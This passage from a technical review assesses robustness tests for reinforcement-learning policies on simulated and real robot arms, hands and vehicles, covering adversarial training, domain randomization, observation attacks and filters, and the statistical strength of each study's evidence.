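Real robots usually face several changes at once, so Chen and colleagues built two compound tests from published lists of simulator variations. They ran the tests on the strongest online method, ATLA with memory and the SA penalty, and the strongest offline method, RORL.

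- Hopper's friction, mass and motor strength vary, something pushes its torso, its torques are noisy, and its commands arrive 8 to 16 milliseconds late.
- Pusher, an arm that pushes an object to a goal, has altered masses, joint damping and motor strength, noisy readings and an irregular control period. The goal also moves by 25 centimetres.

Changed dynamics lower the score most in both tests. On Hopper, delay has the second-largest effect and lowers the score by about two thirds, because a late command makes a balancing robot fall. On Pusher, moving the goal has the second-largest effect and lowers the score by about a quarter. Applying all the changes together lowers the score more than any single change and leaves both methods below half of their nominal score. *LIBERO-Plus* found a similar pattern for vision-based manipulation, where pairs of changes reduced performance more than expected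 from their separate effects.

The finding that dynamics matter most depends on the size of each change. The Pusher test multiplies the nominal mass of the arm's links by 0.03 to 32 and the nominal joint damping by 0.02 to 1,800. It draws these factors on a logarithmic scale, so the damping is more than ten times its nominal value in about 45% of draws. Few policies trained on the nominal arm could control one with a thousand times the damping. The sensor noise is only an eighth of each reading's normal spread. The Pusher result therefore can't show that an engineer should worry about friction before sensor noise.

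The Hopper ranges are more realistic. Mass varies by less than 20% and motor strength by at most 16%, though friction can fall to 38% of its nominal value. A loss of more than half under these conditions is more worrying. The policies had also never trained on the combination, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether doing so would help.

### The same success rate, different strain on the arm

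A drawer task in the robot simulator Isaac Lab is the clearest example of what a success rate can miss. A Franka arm has to pull a drawer open by more than 30 centimetres. All 14 test conditions fall outside the range used in randomized training. They include a slippery or sticky handle, a lighter or heavier cabinet, weaker or stronger motor gains, and commands that arrive 50 or 67 milliseconds late. Each method has three training runs, each tested on 128 episodes per condition, for a total of 5,376 episodes per method.

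PPO with domain randomization opens the drawer in 99.6% of episodes. SPiDR, which trains under a safety constraint and adds a penalty where randomized simulators predict different next states, does equally well. The program also tracks a measure related to the arm's joint limits, whose total over an episode should not exceed 20. SPiDR stays within this limit in 84% of episodes, and PPO with domain randomization in none. On a real arm, a policy that regularly works against the joint limits could trigger a protective stop or wear out the hardware, which the success rate would not show.

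The randomized policy's training rewarded only the task and ignored the cost budget, whereas SPiDR's training included the cost, so the comparison doesn't show that randomization makes an arm unsafe. It also lacks a method that combines ordinary randomization with a plain cost constraint, so it doesn't show how much SPiDR's extra penalty contributes. It does show that a constraint that matters on the real arm has to be part of both training and testing.

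### A vision-language-action model under eight changes

Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned π0.5, a vision-language-action model, to insert a battery into a computer mouse with two arms. They then varied eight factors one at a time in simulation. The model kept 95% of its nominal performance at the largest change in gravity, but 33% at the strongest image blur.

Blur lowers performance more than darkening does, even though it changes the image less. By Chen and colleagues' measure, the strongest blur alters the image by only 13%, while the brightness test alters it about seven times as much with almost no loss in performance. Blur probably removes the fine edges that the arms need to line up the battery, while a darker picture preserves them. A budget that limits only the total change to an image would count the nearly harmless darkening as the larger change.

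This test measures how closely the arms follow a recorded demonstration. A value of 0.33 doesn't mean that the model inserts the battery a third as often, because a small deviation at the end could ruin the insertion and a large one earlier might not matter. The gravity result is also less impressive if a low-level controller holds the arms on their commanded path. Still, the ranking is the reverse of the one on Hopper and Pusher, where changes in dynamics reduced performance the most, so which change matters most depends on the robot and on how it senses its surroundings.

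### Filters that do more harm than the attack

Retraining a policy takes a lot of computation, so Mohan and colleagues test seven filters that process the observation before the policy receives it. The tests cover 192 combinations of policy, attack and filter in two simple tasks, LunarLander and a simulated motorway called Highway. Some attacks use one gradient step, some use several, and others change only the few most influential readings. The score is the average return over perturbation budgets from 0 to 0.05, divided by the return without an attack or filter, so 1 means no loss.

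Averaging takes the mean of the last three observations. Outlier clipping limits readings that are far from recent ones, and the detector replaces suspicious observations with the last one that looked clean.

| Task, policy and attack | No filter | Averaging | Outlier clipping | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, DQN, one step | 0.79 | 0.81 | −0.45 | −2.02 |
| LunarLander, SAC, several steps | 0.59 | 0.75 | −0.85 | −0.63 |
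| Highway, SAC, several steps | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.17 |

DQN estimates the value of each action in a short list. The attack reduces its lander's return by about a fifth, but the lander does far worse with the detector than with no protection. This is probably because a lander's readings change quickly during a normal descent, so a detector that treats fast change as suspicious gives the policy old or distorted readings when it needs current ones.

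The bottom row shows this more clearly, since the attack does no harm there and the filter causes the whole loss. It also contradicts the paper's abstract, which says that temporal smoothing consistently performs well. Averaging helps the SAC lander considerably but nearly halves the SAC car's return. The car keeps moving while its policy averages old positions, so the filter in effect adds a delay.

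Some of the other results reflect the policies more than the filters. The PPO policy on Highway scores exactly 1.000 under every attack with every filter. A policy that ignores its observations, like the coin flip in the three-state example, would produce the same result. The PPO lander was so weak before any attack that several attacks raised its score.

### Which tests use an adaptive attacker

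RoAd-RL does not test against an adaptive attacker, who would know the defence and design the attack to get past it. Its attack program has access to the policy but not to the filter. The program finds a reading that would fool the unprotected policy, and the filter then alters that reading. Even the gains from averaging may therefore disappear against an attacker who takes the averaging into account. The search for these readings also seems weak in places. Against the DQN lander, the attack with several steps does less damage than the single-step attack with the same budget.

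ARB4WM tests defences against both ordinary and adaptive attacks. Zhang and colleagues protect the camera input with image compression, a median filter or random noise. The ordinary attacker ignores the defence, while the adaptive one calculates how each pixel affects the policy after the defence has processed the image. They measure the share of lost performance that the defence restores. If a score falls from 900 to 300 under attack and the defence brings it back to 600, the recovery is one half.

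Compression and the median filter recover the most performance against the ordinary attacker, but their benefit also shrinks the most when the attacker adapts. The benefit of random noise changes less between the two tests only because it is small in both. Filtering works best in a task where an arm slides a plate, because the plate and goal remain recognizable in a blurred image. It works worst in a task that requires balancing a thin pole on a cart.

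In the same benchmark, the damage an attack does depends on which part of the agent it targets. Zhang and colleagues attack four agents from the Dreamer family on 20 tasks, half of them manipulation tasks from the MetaWorld simulator. Two of the five attacks target the policy's output, one targets the agent's estimate of future reward, and two target the internal state and predictions of the world model. The attack on estimated future reward does the most damage in 32 of the 80 combinations of agent and task, and an attack that makes the policy's actions more random does the most in 28. The two attacks on the world model together do the most damage in only 8 combinations, although they still do much more than random noise.

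R2-Dreamer, the most robust of the four agents, has an average success rate in manipulation of 98% without an attack. Averaged over all budgets, the rate is 87% under random noise and 47% under the attack on action randomness. An attacker doesn't always need the agent's parameters. In a simple reaching task, image changes computed for one agent also cut the average scores of the three others to about a quarter of the maximum.

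The effect of an attack also depends on its timing. On four control tasks, R2-Dreamer's average score is 0.58 when the attacker alters every image, 0.75 when it alters only those in the first half of the episode, and 0.81 when it alters only those in the second half. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between the halves to errors that persist in the agent's memory. This is plausible, but a robot that falls early also loses more reward than one that falls late, even if it has no memory. When every fourth image is altered on a fixed schedule, the score is 0.94, but rare attacks can still do serious damage if the attacker chooses when to make them. In Fan and colleagues' driving experiments, attackers that chose their timing caused crashes in most episodes with about three false readings.

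RobustRLlib and Robust-Gymnasium fall between these two approaches. Robust-Gymnasium lets users plug in any algorithm as the adversary. In its featured example, a large language model receives a task description, the current state and the reward, and outputs a false state. RobustRLlib computes false readings from the tested policy, but only with the maximal action difference attack, which did much less damage to an undefended Hopper policy than a trained adversary.

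RobustRLlib's budgets of 0.02 and 0.05 are also smaller than the 0.075 that ATLA trained with on Hopper, if both use the same units. According to the library's documentation, the attack requires a policy without memory, but the ATLA policy that placed first under false observations has memory, and Chen and colleagues do not explain how they attacked it. They also did not train a new adversary against each finished policy, which Wu and colleagues did for RACER. ATLA's first place is therefore good evidence of robustness to noise and weak attacks, but not to the worst case it was designed for.

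## Tests on real arms and hands

A policy that works on a real arm after robust training might have worked without it, because the simulator was already accurate enough or the task tolerated errors. To find out, researchers have to train a second policy in the same way but without the robust component, and run both many times on the same hardware. The comparison of random forces and random parameters on the Sawyer arm included such a control, as did the October RobustVLA test with π0. Researchers also have to consider whether the disturbances in the test resemble those in training, because a policy can resist a familiar push and fail under a new one.

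### A second arm that pulls the object away

In *Supervision via Competition* (2016), Pinto, Davidson and Gupta, who later worked together on RARL, trained a two-armed Baxter robot to grasp objects while an adversary tried to dislodge them. The grasping network takes a small patch of the camera image and predicts how likely a grasp there is to succeed at each of 18 gripper angles. They used two kinds of adversary. One shakes the gripper, choosing among 15 combinations of hand orientation and shaking direction. The other grabs the object with the robot's second arm and pulls, choosing among 36 grips. Each grasp is a single decision. The robot collected all its grasping data in the real world, so the experiment involves no transfer from simulation.

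The adversary makes the training data more informative. A force sensor in the gripper registers a success whenever the fingers hold something, even if the object is about to slip out. With an adversary, a failed grasp still gets a training target of 0, but a successful one gets

$$y = 1 - \alpha \max_u \Phi(u),$$

where $\Phi(u)$ is the predicted chance that the adversary's move $u$ dislodges the object, and $\alpha$ sets how much this counts. If $\alpha$ were 0.5 and the adversary's best move had a 60% chance of success, the target would be 0.7. The network therefore learns to prefer grips that are hard to break.

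The control policy learned without an adversary from 56,000 grasps, while the final adversarial policy learned from roughly 51,000. Each policy then tried ten times to grasp each of ten new objects. The table gives success rates in percent. For the full-force tests, the researchers also added rubber to the fingers and searched the image more thoroughly.

| Training | 20% of full grip force | Full grip force |
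|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 47 | 68 |
| Shaking | 58 | 80 |
| Shaking, then snatching | 65 | 82 |

A gain of 14 points over 100 attempts is probably not due to chance, but the gain depends heavily on the object. At full force, the final policy did better on five objects, equally well on four, and worse on a hand tool, where its successes fell from ten to six. The difference between the two adversaries at full force is too small to draw a conclusion from.

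A grasp counted as a success if the robot lifted the object 30 centimetres. Nothing shook or pulled the object during the test, so although the experiment is good evidence that the adversary improved ordinary grasping on this robot, it doesn't measure how well the grasps resist a pull.

### People as adversaries

In *Robot Learning via Human Adversarial Games*, Duan, Wang and colleagues (2019) replaced the second arm with a person. The Baxter robot was simulated, so the study doesn't provide evidence about real arms. Each of the 25 participants watched the robot grasp one object, then used the keyboard to pull the object in one of six directions. The robot received a reward of 1 for a grasp that held, less for one that the participant broke, and 0 for a failed grasp. Training took 45 grasps, or about ten minutes.

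Each policy then made 50 attempts, with a pull in a random direction after each grasp. The cells show success rates in percent before and after the pull. The last column shows the average across five participants for each object.

| Object | No adversary | Simulated adversary | Human adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 14 / 4 | 60 / 38 | 67 / 40 |
| T-shape | 52 / 34 | 76 / 54 | 64 / 47 |
| Half-nut | 40 / 36 | 42 / 38 | 40 / 36 |
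| Round nut | 80 / 40 | 54 / 50 | 72 / 46 |
| Stick | 50 / 18 | 64 / 54 | 93 / 67 |

Without adversarial training, an average of 26% of grasps across the objects survived the pull, compared with 47% with either kind of adversary. Most of the improvement comes from the bottle and the stick, which the robot could easily pick up with a weak grip. The half-nut has curved areas that hold firmly anyway, so adversarial training didn't improve its grasps. The results in the columns without a human appear to come from one trained policy per object, so a figure such as 14% for the bottle may partly reflect an unlucky training run.

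Overall, the results didn't support Duan and colleagues' prediction that people would be better adversaries than a trained network because they understand how objects move. Almost any pull dislodged a badly held bottle, so this understanding gave no advantage. Some participants also became less adversarial, and one reported no longer using the pulls that were difficult for the robot. A person may still help when only one direction of pull breaks the grasp, as with the stick, which came loose only when pulled along its length.

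### Altered joint commands on a real claw

The clearest control on real hardware comes from Jian, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Skill Learning for Robust Manipulation*. They trained a robot claw called D'Claw in simulation to turn an object by 180 degrees within 40 steps. An adversary adds its own command $\bar a$ to the policy's command $\hat a$ at every joint:

$$a = \hat a + \alpha\,\bar a .$$

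Both commands lie between −1 and 1, and training used $\alpha = 0.6$. Unlike the mixing model of Tessler and colleagues, this formula doesn't scale down the policy's own command. The comparison policy trained with plain SAC for the same number of episodes.

Both policies then ran on the physical claw without further training. The table gives success rates in percent over 50 attempts at each strength $\alpha$.

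| Disturbance | Training | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | SAC | 100 | 88 | 82 | 38 |
| Random | SAC with adversary | 100 | 98 | 94 | 92 |
| Trained adversary | SAC | 100 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained adversary | SAC with adversary | 100 | 86 | 4 | 2 |

Without a disturbance, the plain policy succeeded every time, so transfer to this claw didn't require adversarial training. Adversarial training did make the policy more resistant to altered commands. At a strength of 0.5, the two policies differ by 84 points, far too large a gap to be due to chance. At 0.8, the adversary can cancel all but a fifth of a full-strength command, and at 1.0 it can cancel the command completely, so no policy could be expected to do well there. Under random noise of strength 1.0, which often pushes in a helpful direction or not at all, the adversarially trained policy still succeeded in 92%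 of attempts.

In these tests, Jian and colleagues altered the joint commands in software, as they had in training, using the adversary trained alongside the robust policy. They didn't train a new adversary against the finished policy, push the claw, or change its friction.

The tests against a physical opponent were run only in simulation. One arm had to pick up a block and place it at a goal while a second arm interfered. The second arm learned to knock the block off the table, or to obstruct the first arm when it couldn't reach the block in time. Against this opponent, the adversarially trained arm succeeded in about 50% of attempts and the plain SAC arm in about 30%. When the second arm moved at random, the plain SAC arm did slightly better than the adversarially trained one.

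### How the cube-solving hand was trained

The best-known transfer to a robot hand used randomization on a far larger scale. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained a policy for the five-fingered Shadow Dexterous Hand entirely in simulation. Standard software computes the moves that solve the cube, and the policy must carry them out with one hand by flipping the cube to bring another face to the top and rotating the top face 90 degrees.

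In earlier work, the team had set the simulator's ranges by hand, which took a lot of tuning. Automatic domain randomization (ADR) widens them as the policy improves:

1. Every physical parameter starts at one value, calibrated to the real hand.
2. The program picks one parameter and fixes it at the lower or upper end of its current range. It draws the other parameters at random from their ranges.
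3. The policy runs in this simulator, and the program records how many goals it achieves.
4. After enough runs at that end, the program averages the results. If the average is above an upper threshold, it moves that end outward by a fixed step. If the average is below a lower threshold, it moves the end inward.

Suppose friction currently ranges from 0.5 to 0.7. If the policy does well at 0.7, the upper end may move to 0.72, while the lower end stays at 0.5 until the policy does well there too. (The published pseudocode adds the step at both ends, but widening the range at its lower end requires subtracting it.) Between these checks, ordinary training episodes draw every parameter at random. To track progress, Akkaya and colleagues average the logarithm of the range widths over all $d$ parameters,

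$$\mathcal{H} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\big(\phi_i^H - \phi_i^L\big),$$

where $\phi_i^L$ and $\phi_i^H$ are the ends of range $i$. Doubling every range raises this figure by 0.69.

ADR avoids starting with simulators in which the policy can't learn anything. But it widens each parameter's range according to what the policy can handle, not what the real hand is like. The range may become very wide for a parameter that hardly matters, while the range for an important one stops short of its true value. ADR also checks one extreme value at a time, so it can't single out a harmful combination of several.

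The simulator varies properties such as the cube's size, friction, gravity, command delays and play in the motors. Observation noise has one part that changes at every step and another that stays fixed for an episode to represent persistent sensor errors. The simulator also applies disturbances from randomly generated networks, rather than from a trained adversary as in RARL, to represent physical effects it doesn't model.

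The cube policy has an LSTM memory. Akkaya and colleagues argue that with enough variety in training, the network can't memorize a solution for every simulator and has to learn to adapt while it runs. Memory made performance worse on the Sawyer arm, but those episodes lasted only six to eight seconds. The cube policy had up to 64 seconds for each goal and up to 50 goals in an episode, so it had much more time to learn how the hand and cube behaved.

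### How often the hand solved the cube

On the real hand, Akkaya and colleagues gave each policy ten attempts at a fixed scramble. The best ADR policy completed at least half of the sequence in 60% of attempts and all of it in 20%. A policy trained with hand-set ranges never got halfway. In these attempts, sensors built into the cube measured the angle of each face. When the policy relied on cameras for the face angles too, it completed at least half of the sequence in 20% of attempts and never completed all of it.

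The difference between six successes in ten attempts and none in ten is unlikely to be due to chance. The success rate for a full solution is much less certain, because two successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56%.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of ADR. The team trained the cube policy for several months, on 64 graphics processors and 920 other machines, and accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience. During that time they improved the simulator, the network and the training settings. Better calibration of the simulated finger joints significantly improved performance by itself. The result is strong evidence that a policy trained only in simulation can control a complicated real hand, but weaker evidence of how much the automatically widened ranges contributed.

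The researchers then disturbed the hand in ways it had not encountered in training. They put a rubber glove on it, tied two fingers together, covered it with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. The hand could still do most flips and rotations, though less well than usual. These disturbances were physical and unfamiliar, which makes them more informative than noise added in software. But the researchers reported no success rates for these demonstrations and did not repeat them with a policy trained on narrower randomization, so they can't show that ADR produced the tolerance.

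### One arm, five training schedules

A controlled comparison requires a simpler task. Josifovski, Malmir and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of Randomization Effects on Sim2Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, used two joints of a KUKA arm, which had to move its tip to a target and keep it there. They varied three things in training:

- delays of up to one second in the observations
- the stiffness and damping that determine how each joint follows its commands
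- sensor noise of up to 10%

They chose these ranges by widening each one until a policy trained without variation lost more than 10% of its performance. Every strategy used PPO for 40 million steps, with five training runs:

| Strategy | First 31 million steps | Last 9 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| No randomization | No variation | No variation |
| Fine-tuning | No variation | One property at a time |
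| Curriculum | No variation | One property, then two, then all three |
| Late randomization | No variation | All three |
| Full randomization | All three | All three |

The policies were then tested on the same 50 targets in an undisturbed simulator and on the real arm. In training, full randomization had done worst, ending 14% below a conventional controller that calculates the joint movements directly, while the other strategies ended about 4% below it. On the real arm, full randomization did best and came closest to its simulated performance. The other strategies did much worse on the arm than in simulation.

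Because the robot, algorithm and targets were the same throughout, this is better evidence than the cube experiment that randomization itself caused the improvement. It doesn't show which of the three properties mattered most, because the most successful strategy varied all of them together. It also doesn't show that starting randomization early helps, because the fully randomized policy had 40 million steps of varied experience, more than four times as much as any other.

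Fine-tuning usually did at least as well as the other two strategies that began without variation. This is surprising because its last stage varies only one property, while the curriculum ends with all three. Josifovski and colleagues tested every order of the properties in case the last one had too much influence.

A one-second delay lasts 50 control steps, probably far longer than the real arm's delay. Such wide ranges may be harmless in a slow task with two joints and no contact, but wider ranges made training unstable on the torque-controlled Franka arm. The KUKA tests included no pushes or payloads, so they measure transfer under normal conditions, not resistance to further disturbances.

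### Touch and motor randomization on a five-fingered hand

More recent work on dexterous hands relies on better sensing and motor models as well as randomization. In *Closing the Reality Gap*, Dong, He and colleagues (2025) trained policies for the xHand, a five-fingered hand with 12 motors, and ran them on the real hand without fine-tuning. One grasps objects with a requested force, and the other keeps turning a cube in the hand, 90 degrees at a time.

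Each fingertip has 120 touch sensors. To simulate them quickly, the program calculates how far each sensor point has sunk into the object and treats the force as proportional to that depth. The real hand has no torque sensors at its joints, so the team calibrated the motor current as a substitute.

Training varied the objects' friction, damping and bounciness, and the grasping task also varied their size, shape and mass. The motors varied too. Play in the gears creates a small dead zone in which a command produces no torque, and a motor loses torque as it speeds up:

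$$\tau_{\max}(\dot q) = \tau_0\left(1 - \frac{|\dot q|}{\dot q_{\max}}\right).$$

A motor running at half its top speed $\dot q_{\max}$ can deliver only half its stall torque $\tau_0$. The simulator draws new values for each motor's gear play, torque limits, controller gains and efficiency at the start of every episode.

The cube policy made ten attempts with each combination of inputs on the real hand. The table shows some of the results.

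| Inputs to the policy | Average turns before failure | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Touch and cube orientation | 25.1 | 8–55 |
| No measured cube orientation | 11.2 | 2–24 |
| No touch | 1.1 | 1–2 |
| Orientation in a different mathematical form | 2.9 | 1–6 |

Touch had a clear effect, since every attempt without it ended after one or two turns. In the last row, a continuous description of rotation is replaced with quaternions, in which two different sets of numbers can describe the same orientation. This change reduced performance almost as much as removing touch, although it has nothing to do with physical robustness.

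Even the best policy failed after 84 seconds on average. Its results correspond to roughly a 4% chance of failure per turn. It also relied on an orientation sensor inside the cube, which ordinary objects don't have. Without that sensor, the chance of failure per turn about doubled.

Dong and colleagues attribute the policy's robustness directly to extensive randomization. They didn't test this, because in their experiments they removed sensor inputs and parts of the reward but never the randomization. The grasping policy also held irregular objects it hadn't been trained on, but the paper shows these as examples and doesn't report success rates for them. The hand was fixed in place, and the simplified touch model leaves out sideways forces, which matter when an object starts to slip.

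### A real hand that still needed corrections

Su, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *RFS*, combined disturbances in simulation with learning from human corrections on the real robot, a Franka arm with a LEAP hand. They began with about 400 demonstrations per task in simulation and trained a flow-matching policy, which turns random noise into an action, as π0 does. Their method, residual flow steering (RFS), leaves this policy unchanged and trains a small second policy to control it:

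$$a = F(s, a_0) + a_r .$$

Here $F$ is the original policy, and the second policy chooses both the starting noise $a_0$ and a correction $a_r$. Changing $a_0$ can select a different way of grasping from the demonstrations, while $a_r$ can shift the hand slightly to a position that no demonstration contains.

The second policy learned in simulation with PPO, while random disturbances struck each joint every two to five steps. It then served as the teacher for a policy that works from depth-camera data, with noise added to the images and camera positions. In simulation, the teacher succeeded in 90% of grasps and 94% of pick-and-place attempts. On the real robot, the camera policy succeeded in only 43% of grasps and 50% of pick-and-place attempts, even with familiar objects. It closed the hand too early, gripped loosely, or released objects at the wrong time or place. The disturbances and image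 noise were not enough for reliable transfer, although worse sensing may account for part of the drop, since the teacher had exact information about the objects.

The team then collected 50 demonstrations in which a person corrected the robot's movements near the table. The corrections were at most 1.5 centimetres for the hand's position and 0.05 radian for the fingers. The team trained the second policy on these recordings with offline reinforcement learning. The results table gives real-robot success rates in percent, for pick-and-place and then for grasping.

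| Method | Familiar objects | New objects |
|---|---|---|
| No real data | 50 / 43 | 40 / 30 |
| Imitation of real data | 40 / 73 | 23 / 35 |
| Imitation of real and simulated data | 60 / 83 | 46 / 48 |
| Corrections $a_r$ only | 50 / 80 | 36 / 45 |
| Starting noise $a_0$ only | 80 / 70 | 60 / 48 |
| RFS | 90 / 80 | 70 / 74 |

RFS had its clearest advantage with new objects, where it beat both of its partial versions. It still failed in about a quarter of grasps and nearly a third of pick-and-place attempts. With familiar objects, imitation of mixed data was slightly better than RFS at grasping. Plain imitation of a few real demonstrations made pick-and-place worse than no fine-tuning.

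The paper's account of its trials is inconsistent. It describes 20 attempts for each of two familiar objects, but the percentages it reports, 43.3% and 83.3%, don't correspond to whole numbers of attempts out of 40. It also gives the number of new objects as five in one place and seven in another. Small differences in the table therefore deserve little weight.

Simulation training did help in one comparison. When Su and colleagues started from a policy trained only on real demonstrations, RFS raised its grasping success on new objects from 35% to 50%, compared with the 74% it reached after simulation training. But they did not train a policy in the same simulator without the joint disturbances, so the comparison shows only the benefit of simulation training as a whole, and the disturbances' contribution remains unknown.

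Measuring the effect of the disturbances would take many more trials than most of these studies ran. If the disturbances had raised grasping success from 43% to 60%, researchers would need about 135 real attempts with each policy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would also need several training runs per method.

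## Tests on real vehicles and mobile robots

Repeated trials are even harder to arrange with vehicles than with robot arms, because a failure can cause a crash. Most teams drive slowly on short routes. Few also test a policy that they trained without the robust component, although model cars make this comparison practical.

### Model cars at a roundabout

*Zero-Shot Autonomous Vehicle Policy Transfer* (Chalaki, Beaver and colleagues, 2019) tested trained policies in a 1:25 scale city at the University of Delaware. Two to five cars approach a roundabout from the north, and two to eight from the west. One policy sets the acceleration of the first car in each group, while the other cars follow a standard formula for human driving. If every car follows the formula, the northern group has to stop and wait. The trained policies avoided this by slowing the western group early.

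The team trained seven policies with PPO in simulation: one without disturbances, three with Gaussian noise, and three against an adversary whose reward was the negative of the policy's. The noise or the adversary changed the policy's observations, its commands, or both. All seven then drove the model cars without further training. Group sizes varied at random, and the cars started with random delays of up to 1 second in the west and 4 seconds in the north.

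| Disturbance in training | Trials | Mean travel time (s) | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trained policy, formula only | 47 | 23.6 | 0 |
| None | 32 | 22.8 | 0 |
| Gaussian noise, observations | 18 | 23.0 | 0 |
| Gaussian noise, commands | 37 | 23.1 | 0 |
| Gaussian noise, both | 26 | 25.8 | 0 |
| Adversary, observations | 26 | 21.4 | 10 |
| Adversary, commands | 23 | 22.1 | 0 |
| Adversary, both | 29 | 22.1 | 0 |

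The policy trained against an adversary that altered both observations and commands was 0.7 seconds, or 3%, faster than the one trained without disturbances. Chalaki and colleagues give no standard errors, and group sizes varied, so a difference this small could be due to one policy happening to face smaller groups.

The gap to the policy trained with Gaussian noise on both is much larger, at 3.7 seconds, and the paper's abstract emphasizes this comparison. But the adversary could change a command by at most 0.1, while the Gaussian noise on commands had a standard deviation of 0.5. All three policies trained with noise were slower than the one trained without any. The noise may have been strong enough to make them overcautious, so the experiment doesn't show that training against an adversary prepares a car better than training with random noise of the same size.

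The fastest policy was also the only one that crashed. It had trained only against false observations, and its two controlled cars accelerated hard and hit each other. The reward may explain why training didn't prevent this. It encourages speed and penalizes standing still, jerky driving and speeding, but not collisions. So, as in the simulated driving attacks, an adversary trained to lower the reward has little incentive to cause a crash. Chalaki and colleagues trained only one policy of each type, so the crashes could also be the result of one bad training run. The other adversarial policies had no crashes, but 29 trials without a crash are compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 10%.

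### Steering a full-size car from camera images

Tests on full-size vehicles have mostly examined whether a policy trained in simulation transfers at all. Osiński, Jakubowski and colleagues (2019), in *Simulation-Based Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Autonomous Driving*, trained policies in CARLA with PPO and ran them on a passenger car. The policy received a small image from one front camera, a copy of that image with road, markings and obstacles labelled, the car's speed and acceleration, and a navigation command such as "turn left". It controlled only the steering, while a conventional controller kept the speed constant. The network that labelled the image was the only part trained partly on real images.

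The car drove nine routes totalling about 2.5 kilometres at 15 to 30 kilometres per hour. Some of the training maps imitated the test area and covered about half of the routes. Across more than 400 drives, Osiński and colleagues compared ten types of model by the share of the distance each drove without the safety driver taking over. The simulated roads used for training had no moving traffic, so some takeovers were unavoidable.

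Visual randomization improved driving on the road. The standard training used ten weather settings and two levels of rendering quality, and varied the images with noise, blur and brightness changes. A version trained with one weather setting, low rendering quality and unaltered images learned faster in simulation but did worst of the ten versions on the road. This evidence is direct because both versions drove the same car on the same routes, but the researchers trained only one to four models of each type and describe their real-world results as noisy.

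Dynamics randomization did not help. Two further versions were trained with target speed, steering response and delay that varied between episodes, and with noise in the car's own readings. Both drove poorly, and the one with memory did slightly worse than the one without, much as on the Sawyer arm. Osiński and colleagues suspect that their ranges didn't match the real car or that the larger network overfitted.

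The Tartu policies, by contrast, made no meaningful progress in CARLA unless they had trained with varied dynamics. One difference is that Osiński and colleagues had measured the real car's maximum steering angle and steering delay and set the simulator to match. At a low, constant speed, that may have left little mismatch for randomization to cover.

Among models that drove reasonably well, simulation scores were a poor guide to performance on the road. The researchers found a more useful offline test by replaying a human drive and measuring how far each model's steering differed from the driver's. Models with smaller differences tended to drive further without help, although the statistical evidence for this was weak.

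A mistake in the reward also affected the real car. On one simulated bend, the straight line between two checkpoints crossed a curb, and the policy learned to follow that line. The real car then tried to drive over the curb at the same place. More randomization would not have solved this, because the reward favored that route.

### A virtual car for the real one to follow

In *Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Steinecker, Bienemann and colleagues (2025) avoid unfamiliar dynamics by having the policy drive a virtual car. The virtual car starts in the real car's state and then moves according to the simple model used in training, which ignores tyre slip. A second network, trained to imitate the original policy, plans four seconds ahead in steps of 0.1 seconds. A conventional controller steers the real car along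 the virtual car's path.

A second controller keeps the real car one step behind the virtual one. Its acceleration command is

$$a = a_{\text{virtual}} + 1.5\,\Delta\sigma + 1.0\,\Delta v,$$

where $\Delta\sigma$ is the distance by which the real car trails its target position and $\Delta v$ is the speed that it lacks. If it is 0.2 metres behind and 0.1 metres per second too slow, the controller adds 0.4 metres per second squared. If the real car still falls too far behind, the virtual car waits for a step. If the real car overtakes, the virtual car takes two steps at once.

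The team tested this on a closed, paved route of 1.9 kilometres at up to about 40 kilometres per hour. On average, the real car was 2.9 centimetres to the side of the virtual path and 6.8 centimetres from its target position along it. The largest errors, 18.5 and 50 centimetres, occurred as the car moved off.

These errors measure how well the conventional controllers follow the virtual car. Steinecker and colleagues deliberately left the policy's own driving out of their analysis and didn't run another controller for comparison. The task was to repeat a route that a person had already driven, at the same speeds, with no traffic.

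They conclude that the method is robust to changes in tyres, friction and weather, but they varied none of these. The claim is plausible for small changes, which the controllers can correct. It is less plausible on ice, where the virtual car would continue around a bend while the real one slid. The policy would not respond to the slide, because it acts on the virtual car's state. The paper acknowledges that the alignment may fail under a large mismatch such as drifting, and suggests restarting the virtual car from the real car's position when the sideways error becomes too large.

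### A van in three traffic situations

*Sim2Real-AD* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) transferred policies that also control speed and respond to obstacles. In CARLA, such policies usually receive a perfect overhead map of the vehicle's surroundings. On the real vehicle, a pretrained network labels the front-camera image, and a geometric projection converts the labelled image into a rough map in the same format.

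The policy's commands also had to change, because the same steering command turns different vehicles by different amounts. The adapted policy therefore outputs a desired speed and the curvature $\kappa$ of the path. For a vehicle with wheelbase $L$, the steering angle is

$$\delta = \arctan(L\kappa).$$

On a bend with a radius of 20 metres, the curvature $\kappa$ is 0.05 per metre. The test van, with a wheelbase of 3.67 metres, needs a steering angle of 10.4 degrees, while a car with a wheelbase of 2.7 metres needs 7.7 degrees. The policy was first trained with the new commands and perfect maps, then with the rough maps. Calibrating the van took about 30 minutes.

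On a single day in December 2025, Huang and colleagues compared two policies in an electric Ford van on two streets in Madison, Wisconsin. A safety layer limited the van to 15 kilometres per hour. Vision-language models supplied part of the training reward for both policies but did not run in the control loop on the road. The reward for one policy, DriveVLM-RL, has an additional part that reacts to hazards such as pedestrians. Each policy made 20 attempts per situation, and an attempt counted as a success only if the van finished the task without help.

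| Situation | DriveVLM-RL | VLM-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Following a car | 18 | 14 |
| Passing a stationary obstacle | 16 | 5 |
| Stop sign, sometimes with a pedestrian | 15 | 2 |

The differences in the last two rows are too large to attribute to chance. They are evidence for the richer reward, not for the transfer method, because both policies used the same maps and commands, and the van never drove with a policy that lacked these adaptations.

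A simulated test does include such a comparison, but the result is weak. The original policy succeeded in 57% of episodes with perfect maps. With rough maps, it succeeded in 20% without adaptation and in 27% with the full method. Each rate comes from 30 episodes, so the full method succeeded in eight episodes, compared with six without adaptation.

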